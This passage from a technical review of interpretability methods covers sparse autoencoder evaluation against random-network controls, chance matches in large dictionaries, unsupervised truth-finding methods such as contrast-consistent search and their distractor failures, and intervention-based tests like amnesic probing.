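The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activation, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

Suppose a representation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the vector exactly, and so does an activation of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7*α* with two features and 5*α* with one, so training favours the single feature.

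The tokens that activate a feature form a discovered category. Unlike in LSL, a token can belong to several categories or none. Many later SAEs use separate weights to detect features and to rebuild the vector. The TopK design that Heap and colleagues used also replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, which they set at 32 active features per token. Their dictionaries had 64 features for every number in the representation.

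### Scoring features automatically

SAEs produce too many features for people to check by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses only that description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

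On average, SAE features scored higher than random directions in the same network. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. This comparison randomises the directions but leaves the network trained, so it can't show whether the network learned the categories.

Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. They marked tokens in passages, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes where it was not, and a language model used the feature's description to judge which markings were correct. They report the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for 100 randomly chosen features per dictionary.

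Both tests are more lenient than a comparison with OntoNotes, because the description is written to fit the feature. A high score shows that some description fits, but not that the feature matches a category people had already defined.

### Similar scores for trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

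| Version | Word vectors | Layers above | Description scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Random layers | Trained | Random | Often close to trained |
| All random | Random, same mean and variance as trained | Random, same mean and variance as trained | Often close to trained |
| Before training | Original starting weights | Original starting weights | Often close to trained |
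| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance |

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The SAEs' reconstruction errors were closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

In the control, the word "security" gets a different vector each time it appears, so even the trained layers can't identify it. In the random versions, it always enters the network as the same vector. Scores therefore depended more on consistent word vectors than on trained layers.

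Some features in the all-random 6.9-billion-parameter model group identical tokens regardless of their meaning. One feature in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, in layer 4, responded to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

### How word categories survive random layers

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has the structure that an SAE looks for, since any particular word is absent from most positions. Suppose that *z* lists which of many rare things are present at a position, and *D* contains a direction for each. The representation is then *x* = *Dz* plus some noise. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*, the result is

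*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise.

Only the directions change, and the list *z* stays the same, so an SAE trained on the new vectors may find the same categories. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so this explains how categories could survive but doesn't prove that they do.

Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed random noise through a small random network, an SAE could rebuild the output with almost as few active features as when the input was sparse. They do not determine which effect matters more. But structure made from noise has no connection to the text, so the high description scores probably require categories that were already in the text.

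Word identity is therefore probably salient even in a random network, so its salience is not evidence of learning. Labels could explain the same problem in supervised probes on untrained networks, but not in an SAE, which uses no labels.

### Where the trained models differ

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. They took the passages that activated the feature most, added up its activation for each distinct token and computed the entropy of the totals. The entropy is higher if the activation is spread over more tokens.

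In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout because its features responded to unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show that features are abstract.

Entropy and description score are more informative together. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens usually had worse descriptions. The trained models also had features that responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions. One such feature, in layer 16, responded to numbers in addresses and similar references and had a fuzzing score of 0.96. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it is the best evidence in their study that training produced categories that random weights did not.

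How a study defines a match also matters. A feature that responds only to "Monday" would match DATE at the 90 percent threshold that Dalvi and colleagues used, but its F1 would be very low. ELMo's F1 of 0.81 for people is therefore hard to explain with single-word detectors, since the category includes many different names.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse by keeping the language model trained and making part of the SAE random. In one version, the directions used to rebuild the vector were random and fixed. In another, they started random and could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the weights that detect features were random and fixed, and the SAE learned only activation thresholds and how to rebuild the vector.

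They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests:

- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a feature and then predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.50.
- **Sparse probing.** A probe uses the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, from other examples.
- **Causal editing.** Replacing some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

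They report that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the partly random SAEs' scores on sparse probing and causal editing come from different random versions. The table shows results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
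|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random detectors | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No random version matches the trained SAE on both sparse probing and causal editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is fairer to say that the random versions come close to the trained SAEs than that they match them.

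Directions that stay near their random starting points can also reflect more learning than they seem to. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a direction learned from the data. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 times the typical similarity between two random directions.

Random detectors are the most relevant version for discovered categories because they largely fix in advance which tokens a feature responds to. About 30 percent of the features with random detectors scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Many describable features can therefore arise without learned detectors, although the trained SAE's average score of 0.90 suggests that it has far more. The language model was still trained, so even a random detector may respond to something the model learned.

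Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all common ones. The TopK design recovered 43 percent.

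These SAEs therefore had low power, and the three weaker designs may also have low specificity. Each of those three had 3,200 features but recovered fewer than 300 true ones, so most of its features must have been duplicates, unused or unlike anything in the data, even though its reconstruction was good.

### Searching a large dictionary for the best match

When a researcher searches a large dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept, that feature can match by luck because there are so many to choose from. Supervised probes have a related problem, since they can fit labels by luck by combining many numbers.

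Suppose that *m* features have nothing to do with a concept, and a researcher has *n* labelled examples. Each feature's correlation with the labels varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The probability that it exceeds *t* standard deviations is very roughly e^(−*t*²/2). About one of the *m* features will therefore exceed *t* when *m* × e^(−*t*²/2) = 1, which gives *t* = √(2 ln *m*). The largest correlation due to chance is roughly

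√(2 ln *m* / *n*).

| Features searched | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 73,728 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The last row uses the size of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma. A more exact calculation gives about 0.41 for 100 examples and 0.14 for 1,000, so the formula's estimates are slightly too high. The number of examples matters much more than the size of the dictionary. LSL has only 32 classes, so it is less prone to this problem.

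The formula assumes that the features are independent, that the examples are independent, and that chance correlations follow a normal distribution. Overlapping features act like fewer features, which lowers the maximum. Several passages from one document act like fewer examples, which raises it.

Rare features can badly violate the last assumption. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are "yes" cases, and 10,000 features are each active on three random examples. By chance, about seven of them will be active only on "yes" cases, and each of those seven will have a correlation of 0.53 with the labels.

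The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of examples and test it on another. If the feature matched the concept only by chance, their expected correlation on 1,000 new examples is zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60 percent of its data to train the SAE, 20 percent to select features and 20 percent to test them.

Researchers who report many matches also need to limit the share that are false. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares this problem to screening thousands of genes for a link to a disease. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a correction for false matches to features that might indicate sentiment in film reviews. The method gives every feature an artificial copy that has similar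 correlations with the other features but no link to the labels, then keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies.

Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed, with the method set to keep false discoveries to at most 10 percent on average. The other 75 percent may include real features, because the method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the others and can reject one that largely duplicates another. Enkhbayar's conclusion that they are noise or spurious is therefore too strong.

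### Matches that survive fresh data

Testing matches on new data exposes only those that arose by luck in the original data. A random direction in a trained network usually has a slight but real relation to a concept, and a search through thousands of directions picks out the strongest relation, which will also hold in new text. Korznikov and colleagues attribute good probing scores partly to chance matches in large dictionaries, but some of these matches may be real relations of this kind. A researcher has to repeat the search with a random dictionary of the same size to find out how much the search contributes, and on an untrained network to find out what the network learned.

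Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with untrained ones, whose dictionaries are random, on two trained image models. They searched for the features that best matched human labels, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The best matches improved as the dictionary grew, even in an untrained SAE, so they subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's. The trained SAEs still did clearly better.

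They then tested the matched features on pairs of images that differed in one labelled attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast. A matching feature should switch on or off with the change. Features from the untrained SAE hardly responded. With the TopK design on bird pictures, match scores kept rising up to a dictionary size of 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. So some of the better matches in large dictionaries were probably responding to things that tend to accompany the labelled attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

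### Cases where trained networks or matched features do well

Random networks don't always get scores similar to those of trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones. This fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap was larger in small models.

Heap and colleagues also cite *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which found much more meaningful structure when SAEs were applied to trained chess models than to random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, unlike word meanings, needn't be rare. Another likely reason is that the position of the pieces has to be worked out from the moves. A random network can pass on the identity of a word in its input, but it is unlikely to keep track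 of a chessboard. Concepts that can't be read from single tokens are therefore a better test of learning.

Features chosen by matching can also have the effects their labels suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, searched dictionaries of about 131,000 features from Gemma-2-9B for features that matched tags from question-and-answer sites, such as "baseball". They fixed a matched feature at a high value while the model followed unrelated instructions. Another language model rated whether the answers were fluent, followed the instructions and included the concept.

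With tags from several of the sites, this worked about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, had in the benchmark's results. It also worked much better than SAEs had in an earlier study with the same benchmark. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept still worked better, although the paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

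A feature that matched "baseball" by luck probably wouldn't make a model write about baseball, so this is good evidence that many of the matches were real. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered out features with little effect on the model's output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. But they did not test partly random dictionaries, and the causal editing results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that some of these might also have steered the model fairly well.

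## Does a match show which concept was found, or that the model uses it?

A match with known categories doesn't show which concept was found or that the network uses it, even if the network learned the structure behind the match. A discovered category can agree with human labels on one dataset because it tracks something else that correlates with them there. A network can also represent a category prominently without using it to produce its output. Attempts to locate truth inside language models without true/false labels provide the clearest evidence that a match can mislead about which concept was found.

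### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few features other than truth share this logical structure, so searching a model's activations for it might find truth.

CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's representation of each text. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" representation from every "Yes" representation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. For each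 question, training minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. If the probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.25.

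The loss doesn't depend on the correct answers and can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one.

CCS got 71.2 percent of the answers right on average across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, scored 67.2 percent, and a supervised probe scored 83.7 percent. CCS also transferred well, with probes trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaging 71.8 percent on other tasks.

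CCS matched the true/false labels without training on them, so by the argument Michael and colleagues make for LSL, this looks like a real discovery. But Burns and colleagues also tried the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs varied most. This method ignores logical consistency and still scored 70.1 percent, so the consistency condition that was supposed to single out truth added only about one point.

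### Any yes/no feature fits the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the condition by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the lowest possible value.

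The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They compared CCS with K-means and the direction of greatest variation, running each method from 50 random starts.

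All three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy fell to chance, about 50 percent. K-means and the direction of greatest variation mostly sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many but not all runs.

The extra word is the same in both texts of a contrast pair, so a probe that detected only that word could not give the two texts opposite probabilities. The probes must have relied on how the model combined the word with the answer "positive" or "negative". This combination is useless for judging a film review, but it was more prominent than the sentiment.

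A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The methods' predictions then closely matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, but it remains unclear which concept the methods found. They may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could also be detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice.

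In a third version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest mostly gave the correct one. The runs differed only in their random starting weights. The other methods mostly gave the correct answer.

A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was harder to distract, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect became clear. Farquhar and colleagues also report that a supervised probe worked well in all their experiments, which would mean the correct answers were still decodable. But the accuracy they report is on the training data, where it can be high by chance when the vectors have many dimensions.

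These results are consistent with the claim that discovery methods find salient features. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods find whatever is most prominent, and Michael and colleagues say something similar about LSL. But the results count against inferring from a match that the salient feature is the concept named by the labels.

### Telling similar concepts apart

Suppose two concepts agree on 95 percent of the examples in a dataset, and a discovered category agrees with one of them on 90 percent. The category must agree with the other on between 85 and 95 percent, so it could match that concept better. To tell which concept it matches, a researcher needs, rather than more examples of the same kind, examples on which the two concepts disagree.

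A researcher could, for instance, test whether ELMo's class of people is really a class of personal names by checking if it includes "Ford" and "Disney" when they refer to companies.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general limit. They studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the shape and colour of objects in pictures, without labels. As a simple example, let *a* and *b* be two independent factors that follow the same normal distribution around zero. Then

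(*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2

are also independent and follow the same distribution. Either pair could have produced the data, and no amount of data can show which one did. The theorem extends this to any set of independent continuous factors, although the alternative factors may be more complicated than sums and differences.

Discovery may still be possible despite the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours the right factors, if the method's assumptions fit that structure. But Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, and found that random starts and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not reliably identify the good models without labels.

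LSL searches a frozen encoder for groups rather than continuous factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. If phrases form well-separated groups, a method may find those groups reliably. But LSL also depends on assumptions, such as the preference for many clear-cut classes, which aren't guaranteed to produce the categories people would choose.

Testing a probe on very different data can rule out some alternatives. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, some supervised and some not, tested on 18 datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36 percent of them reached more than 80 percent of the best accuracy achieved by probes trained on the test dataset. This threshold is easier to meet on hard datasets. If the best probe is 62.5 percent accurate, guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy, which is already 80 percent of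 the best.

Negated statements better test whether probes detect truth or merely likely text. In a comment on the post, one of the datasets' creators reported that truth correlated at −0.63 with the likelihood Llama-2-70B assigned to the text for negated statements about cities, and at −0.89 for negated statements about translations. A probe that detected only likely text should therefore do worse than chance on these statements, but truth probes often still worked. Text likelihood probably doesn't explain those probes' success, but they could still be detecting what most people would say is true.

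### Newer methods and harder tests

Later methods were designed to make the desired concept easier to find. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately to remove distractions, such as Alice's opinion, before searching for truth. The paper acknowledges that the next most salient feature may not be knowledge either.

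Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a dataset by itself. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that obey simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. Llama 3 models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on the correct labels, both on a set of maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

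They also designed a task to make the method fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The question gave the model no hint of this unusual preference. The method did no better than guessing. Whether a poem contains the word "sun" is surely easy to decode with labels, so the discovery method clearly missed a decodable property.

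Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each maths problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers chose one of the two at random and had a character in the prompt agree with it, added punctuation to it, or changed its tense. The character's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points and a different tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement is the most salient of the three, but they infer this from the same drops in accuracy that salience is meant to explain.

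They also used political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked about correctness, almost every method still matched the leaning labels better. A researcher who had tried only the political prompt might have concluded from the good match that the method finds whatever the prompt asks for.

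The only exceptions were methods that combined many directions of high variation. In a similar test with online comments, most methods predicted whether a comment was toxic even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit. The exception was a method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. No method avoided the problem on both datasets. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results.

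### Prominent but unused

Even if a researcher knows which concept a category represents, the network may not use it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is +10 or −10, depending on whether a word is a noun, and the second is +1 or −1, depending on whether it is plural. If the network's output depends only on the second number, clustering the representations into two groups will separate nouns from other words perfectly, but setting the first number to zero won't change the output. The clusters depend only on how the representations are arranged, so they can't show what the rest of the network does with them.

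Ravichander and colleagues' probes decoded tense from networks that did not need it, which shows that an encoder can contain unused information. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the words that revealed the tense in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data. Pretrained word vectors explain much of the result, but not all of it. When the word vectors started out random, probes still decoded tense with 63.1 percent accuracy from a network trained only on the past tense, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for chance.

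They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still detect which strings contained it, with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations encoded less of this useless information but did the task equally well, which suggests that the larger representations had more capacity than the task needed. The networks were LSTMs, which preserve the identity of their inputs even with random weights, so they might have encoded the "c" even without training.

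A property the model doesn't use could still be salient, but these experiments don't show this because they measured only what a supervised probe can decode.

### What removing a property adds

Interventions such as amnesic probing can directly test whether a model uses a concept, but Michael and colleagues did not run one on the categories they discovered. The closest test is an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed information about named entities from a smaller version of BERT. Like the LSL study, it used labels from OntoNotes.

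When Elazar and colleagues removed information about named entity labels from BERT's representations, its word prediction accuracy fell from 94.0 to 83.1 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 92.6 percent, so BERT probably uses something related to named entities. But they removed the information about all the entity labels together, including the distinction between entities and other words, so the result doesn't show whether BERT uses a particular category such as DATE.

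The kinds of errors a network makes after an intervention can be more informative than their number. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from BERT and had it predict hidden words. For 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. In one sentence it replaced "of" with "say". We would expect such errors if BERT uses part of speech to decide what kind of word to predict.

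### How removal can mislead

The danger of removing too much, which affected the first results for part of speech, is even clearer for the labels of grammatical links. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure for these labels, BERT's word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 8.7 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7 percent, so the fall was not evidence that BERT uses the labels. The two more precise methods lowered accuracy to 79.5 and 86.8 percent, and these results are evidence that it does.

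Removing too little information about a property can make it look unimportant even when the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues removed only information that a linear probe could read. When they removed coarse part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had probably recovered part of speech from information that the linear probes could not detect.

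An intervention can also remove a property correlated with the intended one. Suppose that a representation contains two numbers, *A* and *B*, each +1 or −1, that agree in 90 percent of cases, and the network uses only *B*. To test whether the network uses *A*, a researcher removes the direction between the averages of *A*'s two classes. Because *A* and *B* are correlated, this direction is (1, 0.8), and removing it turns the vector (1, 1) into about (−0.10, 0.12). In the 90 percent of cases where the numbers agree, *B* shrinks by 88 percent. The network's output may deteriorate badly, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network used *A*.

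The usual controls might miss this mistake. Removing a random direction from a long vector would barely affect *B*, so the intervention on *A* would still look important. Elazar and colleagues used a second control, which gives the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its final step. In this example, the labels for *A* would restore most of the lost performance, because they predict *B* 90 percent of the time. A better control would test cases where *A* and *B* disagree.

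*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring an intervention's completeness (whether it fully removes the intended property) and its selectivity (here, whether it leaves other properties alone). It estimates both with separate "validation probes". If the removal is complete, a validation probe should assign equal probability to every value of the property, and if the intervention is selective, predictions for other properties should stay the same. These probes are supervised, so they can miss information encoded in a form they can't decode, and they can check only the properties for which a researcher has labels.
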